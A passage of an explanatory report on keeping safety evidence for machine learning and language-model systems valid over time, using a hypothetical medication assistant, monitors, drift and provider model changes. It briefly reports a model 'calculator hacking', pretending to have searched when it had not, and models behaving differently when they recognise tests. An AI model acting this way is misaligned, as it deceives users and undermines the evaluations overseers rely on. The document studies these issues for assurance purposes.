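The alarm would be the same whether the change made the assistant more dangerous or less. If 0.4% of answers about children and 0.2% of answers about adults are dangerous, the overall rate rises from 0.24% to 0.28%. If the rates are reversed, it falls from 0.36% to 0.32%. The alarm is a good reason to reopen C3, the claim that real questions resemble those tested, but someone has to grade answers to find out whether C1 still holds.

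Harm can also increase without triggering an alarm. If new medical guidance lowers a maximum dose, the public may keep asking the same questions while the old answers become wrong. This is "concept drift", a change in the relationship between inputs and correct outputs. Only two of the sources in Naveed and colleagues' review monitored it, although changes in the inputs were among the most commonly monitored properties. Input changes are easier to monitor because software can measure them without access to the correct answers.

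*Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) reports on seven focus groups with 37 practitioners in banking, financial technology, industrial technology and e-commerce. Six of the groups kept statistics on their models' predictions, but only four tracked what happened afterwards, such as whether customers bought something. Even then, practitioners found it hard to attribute a change in results to the model, because the rest of the system and the outside world kept changing too.

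Nirujan and colleagues warn that alarms nobody can interpret can lead teams to ignore or disable their monitors. *Understanding Practitioners Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025) cites an earlier survey in which practitioners asked for meaningful alerts that would not overload them.

### SMIRK: a monitor inside a safety case

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case for the machine learning component of SMIRK, a demonstration system that brakes a simulated car for pedestrians. The safety case includes automatic data validation, such as a check on the range of colours that could reveal night-time images added to a daytime dataset.

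SMIRK also has an out-of-distribution monitor, which checks for inputs unlike the training data. The monitor is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. It learned from the training images, so it should reconstruct similar images well and unfamiliar ones badly. If the reconstruction error exceeds a fixed threshold, SMIRK treats the object as an anomaly and doesn't brake for it. This is meant to prevent "ghost braking", where the car stops for something that is not a pedestrian.

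The team tested the monitor on simple shapes such as cubes and pyramids, and it rejected all of them. On the independent test images, SMIRK's results changed as follows:

| Measure | Limit | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| False detections per image, within 80 metres | 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Missed pedestrians, within 50 metres | 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |

SMIRK needed the monitor to meet the first limit, and it still met the second with the monitor on. But the number of images with a missed pedestrian rose from 165 to 2,927. In the published breakdown, a construction worker, the only adult man in these images, accounts for 2,546 of the 2,762 extra misses. The autoencoder was trained on images of people in casual and business clothes, so it may have flagged his work clothes as anomalous. The paper's log of known errors covers children and partly hidden pedestrians but not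 this pattern.

The misses were in single images. In full simulated drives, SMIRK braked in all 25 planned pedestrian scenarios, including four with the construction worker, although two of the 25 ended in a collision. The monitor was so unreliable at close range that the team switched it off for objects less than 10 metres away. An operator that tracked only false detections would have seen a clear improvement. A safety case that cites such a monitor should therefore include how often it rejects real pedestrians, by type of person, and the conditions in which it is inactive.

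### Predicting failures by simulating deployment

Monitoring normally starts after release, when users are already exposed to any problems. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) describes a method that OpenAI developed to get similar information earlier. Much like a shadow run on recorded traffic, the method takes a real conversation with the current model, removes the last reply and has the new model write another. A language model then grades the new replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual content or deceiving the user about tool use.

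The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the team registered three hypotheses in advance:

- The simulation predicts rates of misbehaviour better than assuming they will stay the same as for the previous model.
- It predicts them better than OpenAI's existing tests, which use prompts that made earlier models misbehave.
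- No new kind of misbehaviour occurs in more than about 0.003% of ChatGPT replies.

The data did not support the first hypothesis (*p* = 0.66). Many rates had barely changed, so a forecast of no change was hard to beat. The second comparison favoured the simulation (*p* = 0.047), but the team had corrected errors in the analysis after seeing the outcomes and does not treat this result as confirmatory. The team had also updated the forecasts after GPT-5.4's release, but before looking at the production results.

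The simulation was better than the existing tests at predicting whether a problem would grow or shrink. Across three releases, the rate of a type of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases where the existing tests offered a comparison. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of these cases, and the existing tests in seven. With smaller changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the existing tests in 16.

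The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high, so an operator would have been wrong to treat the forecast as an upper limit. Most of the error came from differences between the simulated and live environments, which engineers can partly fix.

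Another advantage of real conversations over written tests is that a model is less likely to take them for tests, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. When the team asked a model to tell tests from real use, it labelled at least 98.9% of transcripts from every group of conventional tests as tests, compared with about 5% of production conversations. The rate for simulated conversations was much closer to the production rate.

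### The rarest failures an audit can find

The third hypothesis depended on an audit of about 700,000 replies from live traffic, which found no new kind of misbehaviour. Williams and colleagues assumed that there were at most ten new kinds and that the audit would detect any that occurred at least ten times. They calculated that a given kind would have at most a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than ten times if its rate was at least 0.00286%, or one reply in 35,000. At that rate, the sample should contain about 20 cases.

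The assumption that the audit detects everything that occurs ten times is hard to check. The method would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release, but that was one fairly common behaviour, and the team calls this limited evidence. Even perfect detection cannot find a failure that isn't in the sample. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million has only about a 10% chance of containing it.

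### How much evidence E3 provides

E3, the audited sample of production questions, supports C3. A few hundred conversations are enough to measure the broad mix of questions. If 30% of real questions concern children, a random sample of 600 will usually give a figure within four percentage points of that. But the sample can miss rare topics. Methotrexate, a drug that many arthritis patients take once a week and that can kill if taken daily, might come up in one question in 1,000, and a sample of 600 would then have a 55% chance of missing it.

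The operator could also use the audit as direct evidence for C0, by checking the answers that users received. This takes far more conversations. By the 3/*n* rule for a sample with no failures, an audit that catches a share *s* of dangerous answers needs a clean sample of about

*n* = 3/(*s* × limit).

| Limit on dangerous answers reaching users | Answers needed if the audit catches all cases | If it misses half |
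|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2,000 | 6,000 | 12,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 60,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 600,000 |

If an operator has audited 30,000 answers and later learns that the monitor misses half the cases, it has to weaken its claim from one in 10,000 to one in 5,000.

A pharmacist who spent a minute on each answer would need 500 hours to read 30,000. If software screened 60,000 answers and wrongly flagged 2% of the safe ones, like the grader in the earlier example, the pharmacist would have about 1,200 to read. But the calculation assumes that the software is equally likely to detect every dangerous answer. If it never detects overdoses that come from combining two medicines, screening more answers won't reveal them.

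### Harm that the monitor cannot see

A pharmacist can judge the text of an answer straight away, but the operator may not learn for weeks, if ever, whether it harmed anyone. If hospital records arrive after six weeks and the operator releases a new version every month, the records always relate to a version that has already been replaced. A parent who gives a child too much medicine may also not mention the chatbot at the hospital.

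Acting on a prediction can also remove the evidence needed to check it. Practitioners in three of Leest and colleagues' focus groups had this problem. If a hospital's model predicts that a patient will deteriorate and the staff intervene, nobody learns whether the prediction was right. Leaving some patients untreated would test the predictions, but it may be unethical.

Some teams use substitute labels. Nirujan and colleagues describe a registry for medical imaging AI in which a language model extracts diagnoses from radiologists' reports and software compares them with the AI's predictions. Clinical staff can then investigate disagreements. The extracted diagnoses may be wrong, though, and if a radiologist relied on the AI's mistaken reading, the report will agree with the prediction.

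Privacy protections limit the evidence too. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They left out temporary chats, business accounts and conversations with attached files, among others. Suppose the medication assistant's audit covers 80% of conversations and finds one dangerous answer in 10,000. If the rate in the other 20% is ten times as high, perhaps because people ask about riskier drugs in private, the overall rate is 2.8 in 10,000. Removing personal details can also make an answer impossible to grade, since the right dose for a child may depend on age and weight. The safety case should limit its claim to the conversations the audit could cover, or give separate evidence for the rest.

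### Testing the monitor with known cases

An operator can estimate how much a monitor misses by giving it dangerous answers that pharmacists have already identified. If it catches 25 out of 50, the best estimate of its detection rate is 50%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be as low as 38%. Using the lower figure to be cautious, the operator would need almost 80,000 clean answers to support a limit of one dangerous answer in 10,000, rather than the 60,000 needed at a 50% detection rate. The bound on the detection rate and the bound from the clean sample each have a 5% chance of being wrong, so the combined confidence is at least 90%, not 95%.

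The known cases have to resemble those the monitor will meet in production. SMIRK's monitor rejected every cube and pyramid, but this is weak evidence of how it would treat a dog or a plastic bag. For the medication assistant, the test set should include subtle mistakes, such as a correct dose with the wrong interval, as well as obvious overdoses. It should also include safe but unusual answers, because a monitor that flagged every answer would catch all 50 dangerous ones.

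Engineers can test drift detectors by introducing changes on purpose. Nirujan and colleagues describe Augur, a framework that does this during development and compares how well different drift measures track the resulting loss of accuracy. The measures respond to different kinds of change, so a team can choose one that suits its system.

The tests need repeating when the monitor changes, particularly if the monitor is a language model that another company can update. They should also cover what happens after detection. The operator can insert a known dangerous answer into the monitor's live feed, without showing it to a user or counting it in the statistics, and time how long the alert takes to reach the safety lead. This can expose failures that the detection rate doesn't measure, such as alerts going to someone who has left the company. Breck and colleagues similarly advise practising rollbacks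 before an emergency.

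## Tying evidence to a configuration and flagging it when stale

A clean audit from March supports a claim about the assistant that was running in March. Someone may have since edited the prompt or replaced the leaflets the assistant consults, and software can't detect such changes from a results file alone. To flag stale evidence, a pipeline needs a record of the exact configuration that produced each result.

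### The evidence record

For E1, the 600 graded answers, the record might contain:

```
evidence       E1, in support of C1
scope          dosing questions in English, adults and children
result         600 answers graded, 0 dangerous
test           question set version 7, with its hash
grader         two pharmacists, grading guide version 3
configuration  model name and settings; hashes of the prompt,
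               retrieval index and output filter
depends on     model, settings, prompt, retrieval index
produced       3 March 2026, by the evaluation team
expires        1 June 2026
integrity      hash of the results file, signature
```

The "configuration" field is the configuration fingerprint, which records the exact versions of everything in place during the test. The retrieval index is the searchable copy of the medicine leaflets. The "depends on" field is shorter because it lists only the parts that could change this result. The pharmacists graded unfiltered answers, so E1 doesn't depend on the filter, although it was installed during the test.

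If a pipeline hashes each part of the configuration separately, software can tell which part changed. With a single hash for the whole configuration, a change to the filter would make E1 look stale.

The grader's version matters because it affects what the result means. If the pharmacists later decide that omitting a warning about liver disease is dangerous, a result of "0 dangerous" under version 3 of the guide may not be zero under version 4. The producer matters because a team has an interest in its own system passing. Srivastava grades evidence on four levels of independence, from assessment by the team that builds or runs the system to assessment by an outside party with no commercial stake in the outcome.

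### Deciding whether to admit a result

When someone asks whether C1 still holds, the pipeline checks the record in four steps:

1. **Scope.** Does the result cover the questions and users in the claim? If C1 now includes questions in Polish, E1 doesn't cover them.
2. **Configuration.** Does every part listed under "depends on" have the same version in the live system as in the fingerprint?
3. **Age.** Is today's date before the expiry date?
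4. **Integrity.** Does the results file still match its hash, and is the signature valid?

The pipeline admits E1 only if all four answers are yes, so a recent result from the wrong configuration doesn't count. If a check fails, the pipeline keeps the record but stops counting it as evidence. C1 then has no support, but this doesn't show that C1 is false.

Now the operator installs a new retrieval index with leaflets for 300 more medicines.

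| Evidence | Declared dependencies | After the new index |
|---|---|---|
| E1, the 600 answers | Model, settings, prompt, retrieval index | Stale |
| E2, the filter test | Output filter | Valid |
| E3, the audit of real questions | Test questions, retrieval index | Stale |

E1 is stale because the model may now read a different leaflet before it answers. E3 depends on the index if the auditors sorted real questions by the leaflet the assistant retrieved for each one. In that case, questions that matched no leaflet before may now match a new one, so the comparison with the test questions no longer holds. Nobody has to repeat the E2 test, because the operator fed a fixed file of dangerous answers straight into the filter without using the index.

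### Dependencies that nobody declared

The same record for E2 gives the wrong result when the model changes. The dangerous answers in the file came from the old model, which is why C2 reopened in the first example of the loop. But E2's record lists only the filter, which hasn't changed, so the pipeline admits E2 and C2 stays supported.

A pipeline can find some missing dependencies by logging every file and service that a test opens and comparing the log with the record. This would reveal a forgotten dose database but not E2's dependence on the old model, because the test opens only a file of answers. That file needs its own record of which model wrote the answers.

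Settings are also easy to leave out of a fingerprint. On March 4, 2026, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort in Claude Code from high to medium because the interface seemed to freeze while the model was thinking. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), this was one of three product changes behind the complaints, and none of them affected the model weights. A fingerprint containing only the model's name and the prompt would have been the same before and after the change.

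### When the model changes behind its name

The medication assistant's operator rents its model from a provider, so the fingerprint contains the model's name where it should contain a hash. How reliably that name identifies a single version of the model depends on the provider.

Anthropic promises in *Model IDs and versioning* that the weights behind a model ID stay fixed. The request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around the model can change, and Anthropic says this occasionally causes minor differences in behaviour. For some older models, it also accepts shorter names that point to the newest dated version, so an operator that records only a shorter name hasn't identified a fixed model.

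Together AI's *Deprecations* describes a different policy for the openly available models the company rents out access to. When Together AI classifies a new release as an upgrade, it redirects requests for the old name to the new model after three days' notice. Even a name that includes a date can be redirected, as when requests for DeepSeek-V3-0324 go to DeepSeek-V3.1. Three days is enough time to rerun 600 questions, but not to repeat a study of how parents measure doses. An operator that needs the old version can rent a dedicated copy.

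*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes that operators treat model updates like any other software dependency and adopt one only after it passes their own tests. In support, it cites a well-known finding that the share of GPT-4's code that ran directly fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023, and describes this as drift without a version change. But according to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025), the study behind those figures compared explicitly different versions. The drop is therefore better evidence that updates can break software than that providers change models secretly.

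Chauvin's team looked directly for unannounced changes. Every hour, their software sent the letter "x" to a model and asked for one token (a word or part of a word) and the probabilities the model gave to the leading candidates. These probabilities fluctuate even when nothing has changed, so the software compared their averages over 24 requests with their averages over the next 24. The team monitored 189 services from ten providers for more than four months and flagged 37 suspected changes at seven providers, none of them at OpenAI.

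The team had no independent record of when models changed, and two of the providers it asked declined to give details. To limit false alarms, it flagged only shifts far outside a service's normal variation. Hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1 prices, but only 23% of the services that responded on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, supplied the necessary probabilities.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) removed the need for them in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*. Their method first searches for short prompts on which the model is almost evenly split between two opening words. Even a tiny change to the model tends to break the tie, after which the same word comes up every time. An unchanged model with an even split also gives the same word three times in a row a quarter of the time, so the method uses five prompts. An unchanged model would do this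 on all five only about once in 1,000 checks.

Over 23 days, the method found lasting changes in eight of 53 services. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of these. Requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 had started going to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a model about twice the size.

For the medication assistant, a probe like this could replace the missing hash. If the probe's result changes, the pipeline treats the model as changed and E1 as stale. The result doesn't show whether the new model is more dangerous or what the provider did. An unchanged result is weaker evidence than a matching hash that the model is the same, because a change to the model might not affect the first word.

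A provider might also send only some requests to a cheaper model, and E1's 600 answers would then come from two models in unknown proportions. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test for this. The test scores how surprising each reply would be if the advertised model had written it, adjusts for differences that affect all the replies, such as the provider's choice of settings, and then counts the replies that are still unusual.

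With 200 requests, the test wrongly flagged honest providers at most 6.9% of the time. When 10% of replies came from a substitute, it had at least a 69% chance of detecting this in 13 of 16 set-ups. In one of the other three, it never detected the substitute, an earlier release of the same model, even with 400 requests. The team made these mixtures itself rather than taking them from providers caught substituting. The test also requires a copy of the advertised model, so it doesn't work for models whose weights are secret.

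### TAIP: separating evidence from policy

Lupo and colleagues built an admission rule into working software, the Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP) engine, which they present in *Continuous Assurance of Agentic Security Auditors for Software Delivery Decision Gates*. Their experiment applies TAIP to RepoAudit, an AI tool that searches code for bugs. A development team might let RepoAudit block changes to its software, and TAIP assesses whether the available evidence justifies relying on RepoAudit.

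TAIP arranges the claims in a tree. The main claim is at the root, objectives and risks are in the middle, and each leaf is a test with evidence attached. It keeps three things apart:

- *Evidence* records what happened, such as the findings of a run and the model that produced them.
- *Policy* sets the thresholds, the weight of each branch, the maximum age of evidence and what happens at each outcome.
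- *Execution* is the fixed program that applies the policy to the evidence.

This lets an organisation tighten a threshold without altering old results. In one trial, a stricter policy changed the root from "pass with exceptions" to "fail" on the same evidence. A looser policy could also turn a failure into a pass, so anyone reading a verdict needs to know which version of the policy produced it.

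TAIP can also give the root an "inconclusive" verdict, which it does when required evidence is missing or fails the admission check. Every new tree starts in this state. When Lupo's team switched the active model from GPT-4o mini to GPT-4.1, TAIP withdrew the old model's evidence and reported "inconclusive". The policy then determines whether to hold the software change or let it through as a recorded exception. For the medication assistant, C1 would become inconclusive as soon as the new index went live, and the operator would need to decide beforehand whether the assistant may keep answering in the meantime.

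The team ran RepoAudit 80 times, 40 with each model, and kept the results. Updating the verdict for one tree after a policy change took at most 1.1 milliseconds across three changes in a single run. Updating 1,000 trees took at most 1.62 seconds over 30 repetitions, within the team's five-second limit. The 1,000 trees all used copies of one set of evidence with different fingerprints.

These times cover only the recalculation, not running RepoAudit, waiting for the model or collecting the results. For the medication assistant, TAIP might need a millisecond to find that E1 is stale, but asking the 600 questions again would take about an hour, and the pharmacists would then have to grade the answers.

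### How an average can hide a failure

TAIP gives each leaf a score between 0 and 1, the average of its admitted observations. A parent's score is the weighted average of its children's scores:

score = *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + ... , where the weights add up to 1.

Suppose the policy gives C1 and C3 a weight of 0.4 each and C2 a weight of 0.2. C1 and C3 both score 1, but the filter caught only 40 of 100 dangerous answers, so C2 scores 0.4. The score for C0 is then

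0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.88,

which passes a threshold of 0.85. But if the model gives dangerous answers at the 0.5% limit and the filter misses 60% of them, 0.3% of answers are dangerous and reach the user. That is six times the one in 2,000 that C0 was supposed to guarantee.

TAIP lets the policy mark a branch as mandatory. If C2 is mandatory and fails, C0 fails, whatever the average. If C2 fails but isn't mandatory, C0 gets "pass with exceptions". The exception stays attached to the verdict, but a gate that accepts that verdict would still release the assistant.

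Missing evidence can be more misleading than bad evidence. The published formula averages only the children with admitted evidence and rescales their weights to add up to 1. If E2 expired, C1 and C3 would each have a weight of 0.5, and the score for C0 would rise from 0.88 to 1. If E2 is marked as required, its expiry makes the verdict "inconclusive" whatever the score. Since C0 needs all three of its claims, the policy should make all three mandatory and their evidence required, although the weighted average would then have little effect on the verdict.

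### Invalidating evidence in proportion to the change

Under TAIP's rule, if any part of the fingerprint changes, evidence collected under the old fingerprint no longer qualifies. *Recursive Governance* (2026) goes further when a provider releases a new model version. It proposes suspending the affected AI agent at once, discarding its monitoring baseline and reinstating it only after a new validation, with no waivers for agents in its first two tiers. Immediate suspension is safer if nobody knows what depends on the model, but users lose the service even when the change is harmless.

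Srivastava's R-BED framework, published in November 2026, proposes a more selective approach called the Evidence Validity Register. Each record in the register lists the parts it depends on and how critical each one is. When a part changes, someone classifies the size of the change, and a table gives the effect on the evidence:

| Size of change | Critical dependency | Relevant dependency | Peripheral dependency |
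|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Review | No effect | No effect |
| Minor | Retest | Review | No effect |
| Major | Invalid | Retest | Review |

"Review" means a person confirms the evidence still holds. "Retest" means the evidence can support the existing authorisation until a stated deadline, but not a new decision. "Invalid" means the evidence supports nothing, and the claim that relied on it becomes unresolved. In an invented example, a customer-service agent that can issue refunds gets a major model change. Of its four evidence records, one becomes invalid, one needs a retest, one needs a review and one is unaffected.

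With this table, E2's record could list the filter as critical and the model that wrote the test answers as relevant. A major model change would then trigger a retest, but a new retrieval index would have no effect.

The weak point is that someone has to classify the change before seeing any new results. The earlier request for shorter answers could lead to answers that omit the maximum daily dose, but it adds only one sentence to the prompt, so it looks like a patch. If the prompt is only "relevant" to E1, a patch does not affect E1's status. Providers' labels don't settle the classification either. Together AI lists the switch from the 7B to the 14B Mistral model as "Same lineage, upgraded version", while Chauvin and colleagues call the new model entirely different.

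Forgotten dependencies also remain a problem. Under this rule, a record that lists only some of its dependencies can be more dangerous than one that lists none. If a record lists none, any change larger than a patch triggers a retest. But a record that lists the filter and omits the model appears complete, so a change to the model doesn't trigger one.

Small changes can also add up. Fifty edits to the prompt could each count as a patch but together produce a completely different prompt. Srivastava acknowledges that the register doesn't model this and suggests setting a limit on cumulative change. The operator could also compare the current prompt with the one in E1's fingerprint, rather than with last week's version.

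Nobody has tested the register in practice. Srivastava calls it a proposal, and the only software for it is a demonstration script for the refund example. Srivastava's questions for future studies include whether teams can keep such records up to date at an acceptable cost.

### Expiry by date and expiry by change

Evidence can expire on a fixed date or when something it depends on changes. Under Srivastava's rules it is due for review at whichever comes first, and an authorisation to operate can't outlast the final expiry date of the evidence behind it.

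An expiry date alone can leave an outdated result in use for weeks. If E1 is valid for 90 days and the model changes at a random point in that period, the operator relies on the old result for another 45 days on average. At 25,000 dosing questions a week, the assistant would answer about 160,000 questions in that time. Such changes may not be rare. The study of 189 services found 37 suspected changes, a rate of 0.86 per service per year. If they occurred at random, a 90-day period would include at least one about 19% of the time, although the rate varied widely between providers. A shorter validity period reduces the delay but means repeating tests more often, usually when nothing has changed.

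Expiry by change takes effect at once, but only for changes that the pipeline can detect and that the record lists. For example, new medical guidance on a maximum dose makes E1's answer key wrong without changing any hash in the system. An expiry date limits how long such a mistake can last, but only if someone checks the answer key before repeating the test. Otherwise, repeating the test gives E1 a new date even though its answer key is still wrong.

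The right period also depends on what the evidence describes. E3 describes what the public asks, which can change within weeks during a flu season. E2 can reasonably last longer because it describes the filter, which is a fixed program.

### What hashes and signatures prove

If the hash of E1's results file still matches the one in E1's record, then for practical purposes the file hasn't changed since the recorded hash was computed. But anyone who can edit both the file and the record can change a grade and replace the old hash with a new one.

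A digital signature makes changes to an evaluation record detectable. The evaluation server signs the record with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If someone without the secret key alters the record, the check fails. With signed provenance, the key's owner also vouches that a particular run, with these questions and this configuration, produced these results. The signature is still valid if the server recorded the wrong model name or an attacker signed the record with a stolen key.

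A signature also can't show whether other records have been left out. A team could run the test three times, sign all three records and submit only the one without dangerous answers. The server could number each run when it starts, so that a reviewer who receives only run 3 knows to ask about runs 1 and 2.

Hashes and signatures also don't show that a test was relevant. Lupo and colleagues note that provenance records don't determine which claim a result should support or whether it is recent enough, and that TAIP can't correct a wrong label in a benchmark. If all 600 questions were about adults, every hash and signature could be valid while E1 provided no evidence about children's doses. The scope check would catch this only if the record described the questions accurately. In the record above, someone typed "adults and children", and software would accept that description until a person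 read the questions and corrected it.

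## Working out which claims a change affects

If E1 goes stale, C1 and then C0 are obviously in doubt. In a case with hundreds of claims, it is harder to find everything that rested on one result. Engineers call this task change impact analysis. *Safety Case Impact Assessment in Automotive Software Systems* (Kokaly, Salay and colleagues, 2017) cites a study suggesting that engineers spend 50 to 100 hours a year on it. Where a recheck takes seconds, as with ACME's rules, software can rerun everything. The analysis matters most for evidence like E1, which takes up a pharmacist's time.

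### From the change to the top claim

The basic method has four steps:

1. Start from the part that changed and find all the evidence that depends on it, directly or through something else.
2. Suspend each claim that has lost the evidence it needs.
3. Go up one level. If a claim needs every claim beneath it and one of them is suspended, suspend it too. If it still has another complete set of support, leave it standing.
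4. Repeat step 3 until no more claims change.

The first step can involve following a long chain of evidence. Jaradat and Graydon, in *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change*, give the example of a test of how long a component lasts. Its result is used in an analysis of how parts fail, which is then used in an analysis of how failures combine. If the test is out of date, so is the final analysis, even if its own list of inputs doesn't mention the test. Jaradat and Graydon propose recording the inputs of every input so that software can follow the chain, but they had not implemented this when they wrote the paper.

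Steps 2 to 4 are easier to follow with a claim that has two routes of support. Suppose the operator of the medication assistant starts with a limited rollout of 1,250 answers a week and pays a pharmacist to read each one before the user sees it. At a minute per answer, this takes about 21 hours a week. C2 mentions only the filter, so the safety lead rewords it and puts two routes under it:

```
C2  At least 90% of dangerous answers never reach the user
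 |
 +-- Filter route (needs both claims)
 |     C4  The filter catches at least 90% of dangerous answers   E2
 |     C5  Every answer goes through the filter                   E4
 |
 +-- Pharmacist route (needs both claims)
       C6  Pharmacists catch at least 90% of dangerous answers    E5
       C7  A pharmacist reads every answer before the user does   E6
```

E2 is the filter test, and E5 is a similar test of pharmacists. E4 and E6 are logs from the live system.

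| Change | Stale evidence | Effect on C2 |
|---|---|---|
| A new version of the filter | E2 | Stands, on the pharmacist route |
| The pharmacist goes on leave | E6 | Stands, on the filter route |
| Both of these at once | E2 and E6 | Suspended |
| A new model | E2 and E5 | Suspended |

The new model breaks both routes because both tests used dangerous answers that the old model wrote. A second route protects a claim only against changes that leave that route intact. If a change breaks just one route, C2 still stands, but only the other route supports it. Kokaly and colleagues acknowledge that confidence in such a claim can fall even though the claim still follows, and they leave measuring this to future work.

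### Why "supports" links are not enough

A simpler file might record only that C4, C5, C6 and C7 each support C2. Suppose the filter changes while the pharmacist is on leave. C5 and C6 still have valid evidence, so software that looks for any support would pass C2. But the filter is untested, and the pharmacist, however good at spotting mistakes, isn't reading the answers. Software that requires all four claims makes the opposite mistake and suspends C2 whenever one of them fails, which defeats the purpose of having a second route. The file has to record the groups:

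C2 holds if (C4 and C5) or (C6 and C7).

Goswami (2026), in *Assurance Envelopes for Autonomous Coding Agents*, measured what happens when software loses this information. The study examines AI agents that return to an existing program and must determine which earlier test results and proofs still matter for the next change. Goswami's software starts with the claims that the evidence establishes directly, then repeatedly adds any claim whose premises are all present until it can add no more. The evidence is sufficient if this process reaches all the required claims.

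For comparison, Goswami split every rule of the form "*a* and *b* together establish *c*" into two links, "*a* establishes *c*" and "*b* establishes *c*". The software then chose the cheapest evidence that appeared sufficient. In 135 of 267 evaluations on synthetic graphs, that evidence did not support the required claims under the original rules.

All 135 errors came from four of the eight types of graph, those in which some claims need several premises together, and the method failed on every graph of those types. The overall error rate of 51% therefore depends on the mix of graphs in the benchmark and doesn't show how often real safety cases go wrong. One of Goswami's smaller examples, based on an existing program, closely resembles the filter route. It needs evidence both that the program recognises an invalid action and that this judgement controls whether the action goes ahead. When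 the two pieces of evidence were linked separately, either one looked sufficient.

Goswami supplied the required claims and the rules by hand, and the software can't check whether they are right or complete. An analysis that starts from existing claims can't find a missing one. In another example, a version of the video game Pong passed all 21 of its tests but failed a further requirement that the ball's horizontal speed be at least half its total speed. The recorded ratio was 0.481. The test results were still valid, but none of them covered that requirement.

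### False alarms and missed effects

*Safety Case Maintenance*, by Cârlan, Gallina and Soima, reviews 65 papers from 2000 to 2020 that describe 26 approaches to keeping a safety case up to date. It concludes that existing approaches tend to flag more of the case than a change has affected, and it classifies 17 of the 26 as able to raise such false alarms. The accurate approaches handle only particular types of change or system. A link usually shows that a claim depends on something, but not which changes to it matter, so correcting a spelling mistake in the medication assistant's prompt could reopen C1.

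The review also found gaps that could let real effects go unnoticed. Fifteen of the approaches find only the parts of a case that a change affects directly, and don't trace those effects up through the argument. None handles a change in assumptions about the system's surroundings, such as a shift in who uses it, so an engineer has to check by hand every argument that rests on such an assumption. Nine approaches give no guidance on how to update the case. Cârlan and colleagues worked from published descriptions, some of which gave little detail, and their search ended in 2020.

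Kokaly and colleagues, at McMaster University and the University of Toronto, tried to reduce the false alarms. Their basic method marks a part of the case "revise" if its wording refers to something that has changed, "recheck" if it may no longer hold, and "reuse" otherwise. They also describe six kinds of extra knowledge that let software flag fewer parts, each safe to use only if the knowledge is correct. Most of the examples here apply them to the medication assistant.

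| What the software knows | Work it can save | How it could miss an effect |
|---|---|---|
| Which words in a claim refer to which part of the system | After a change of filter, engineers revise only the words about the filter | The new links leave out a part that the old ones covered |
| Which kinds of change matter to a claim | A new grade, "unclear", doesn't affect a claim about answers graded "dangerous" | The claim is really about all answers not graded "safe" |
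| How the premises combine | C2 stands when one route fails | Someone recorded "or" where the claim needs both premises |
| Which edits leave the meaning alone | Renaming the filter changes the text of C4 but requires no new test | The new name refers to a different program |
| Which changes strengthen the evidence | Extending E1 to 1,200 answers, none dangerous, doesn't reopen C1 | The larger test leaves out the hard questions |
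| How test methods affect a safety rating | In a car, dropping a test method may lower the rating behind a claim without casting doubt on the claim | The rules linking methods to ratings are wrong |

Kokaly and colleagues use the example of a car's power sliding door, which must not open or close above 15 km/h. The main control unit checks the speed, and a second switch independently cuts the power to the door's motor above that limit. When the designers remove the second switch, the basic method marks eight parts of the safety case for revision and four for rechecking. The team counts two units of work for each claim, piece of evidence or technical term to revise and one for each recheck, for a total of 48. Linking individual words to parts of the system reduces this to 28, because engineers no longer have to revise every term in a claim that mentions the switch. The team assumed these units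 rather than measuring hours, and calculated the reduction for only this technique.

The example also shows that a change can affect a part nobody touched. Without the second switch, the speed check in the control unit has no backup, so its required safety rating rises from B to C on a scale where D is the strictest.

Reducing false alarms can increase the risk of missing a real effect. Suppose that a change undermines five claims and that checking a claim takes an hour. A cautious tool flags 40 claims, including all five, which causes 35 hours of needless work. A more selective tool flags eight but misses one of the five. It saves 32 hours, but one claim now looks supported when it isn't. Engineers complain about wasted hours, whereas a missed claim may go unnoticed until an accident. A team that adjusts its tool only in response to complaints will therefore tend to make it too selective.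 Checking a random sample of the claims that the tool didn't flag would help estimate how many it misses.

Kokaly and colleagues showed that the cautious method flags every affected part of the existing case if the links between the case and the system are complete. However, it can't identify new claims that a new component requires, such as the earlier one about misread labels.

### The Evidential Tool Bus

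The Evidential Tool Bus (ETB) runs testing and verification tools and assembles a safety argument from their results. Sorokin, Bouchekir and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Continuous Assurance Case Creation for ADS with the Evidential Tool Bus*, tried it on an automated valet parking system, in which the car drives itself from a drop-off zone to a free space. Engineers write the argument as rules in Datalog, a simple logic language. In Datalog, C2 needs two rules:

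```
c2 :- c4, c5.
c2 :- c6, c7.
```

The symbol ":-" means "if" and a comma means "and". Two rules for the same claim are alternatives, so the language keeps the groups that Goswami's simplified links lost. The published parking rules use only "and".

The parking system's main safety requirement is that the car must not hit a pedestrian unless it is standing still. One step turns the written requirements into formal specifications, and later steps use these to test the components and the whole system. If someone changes the requirements, ETB reruns the four goals that the change affects directly. Five others depend on the requirements only through the specifications, so ETB reruns them only if the specifications change. Rewording a requirement without changing its specification would therefore trigger no new driving tests.

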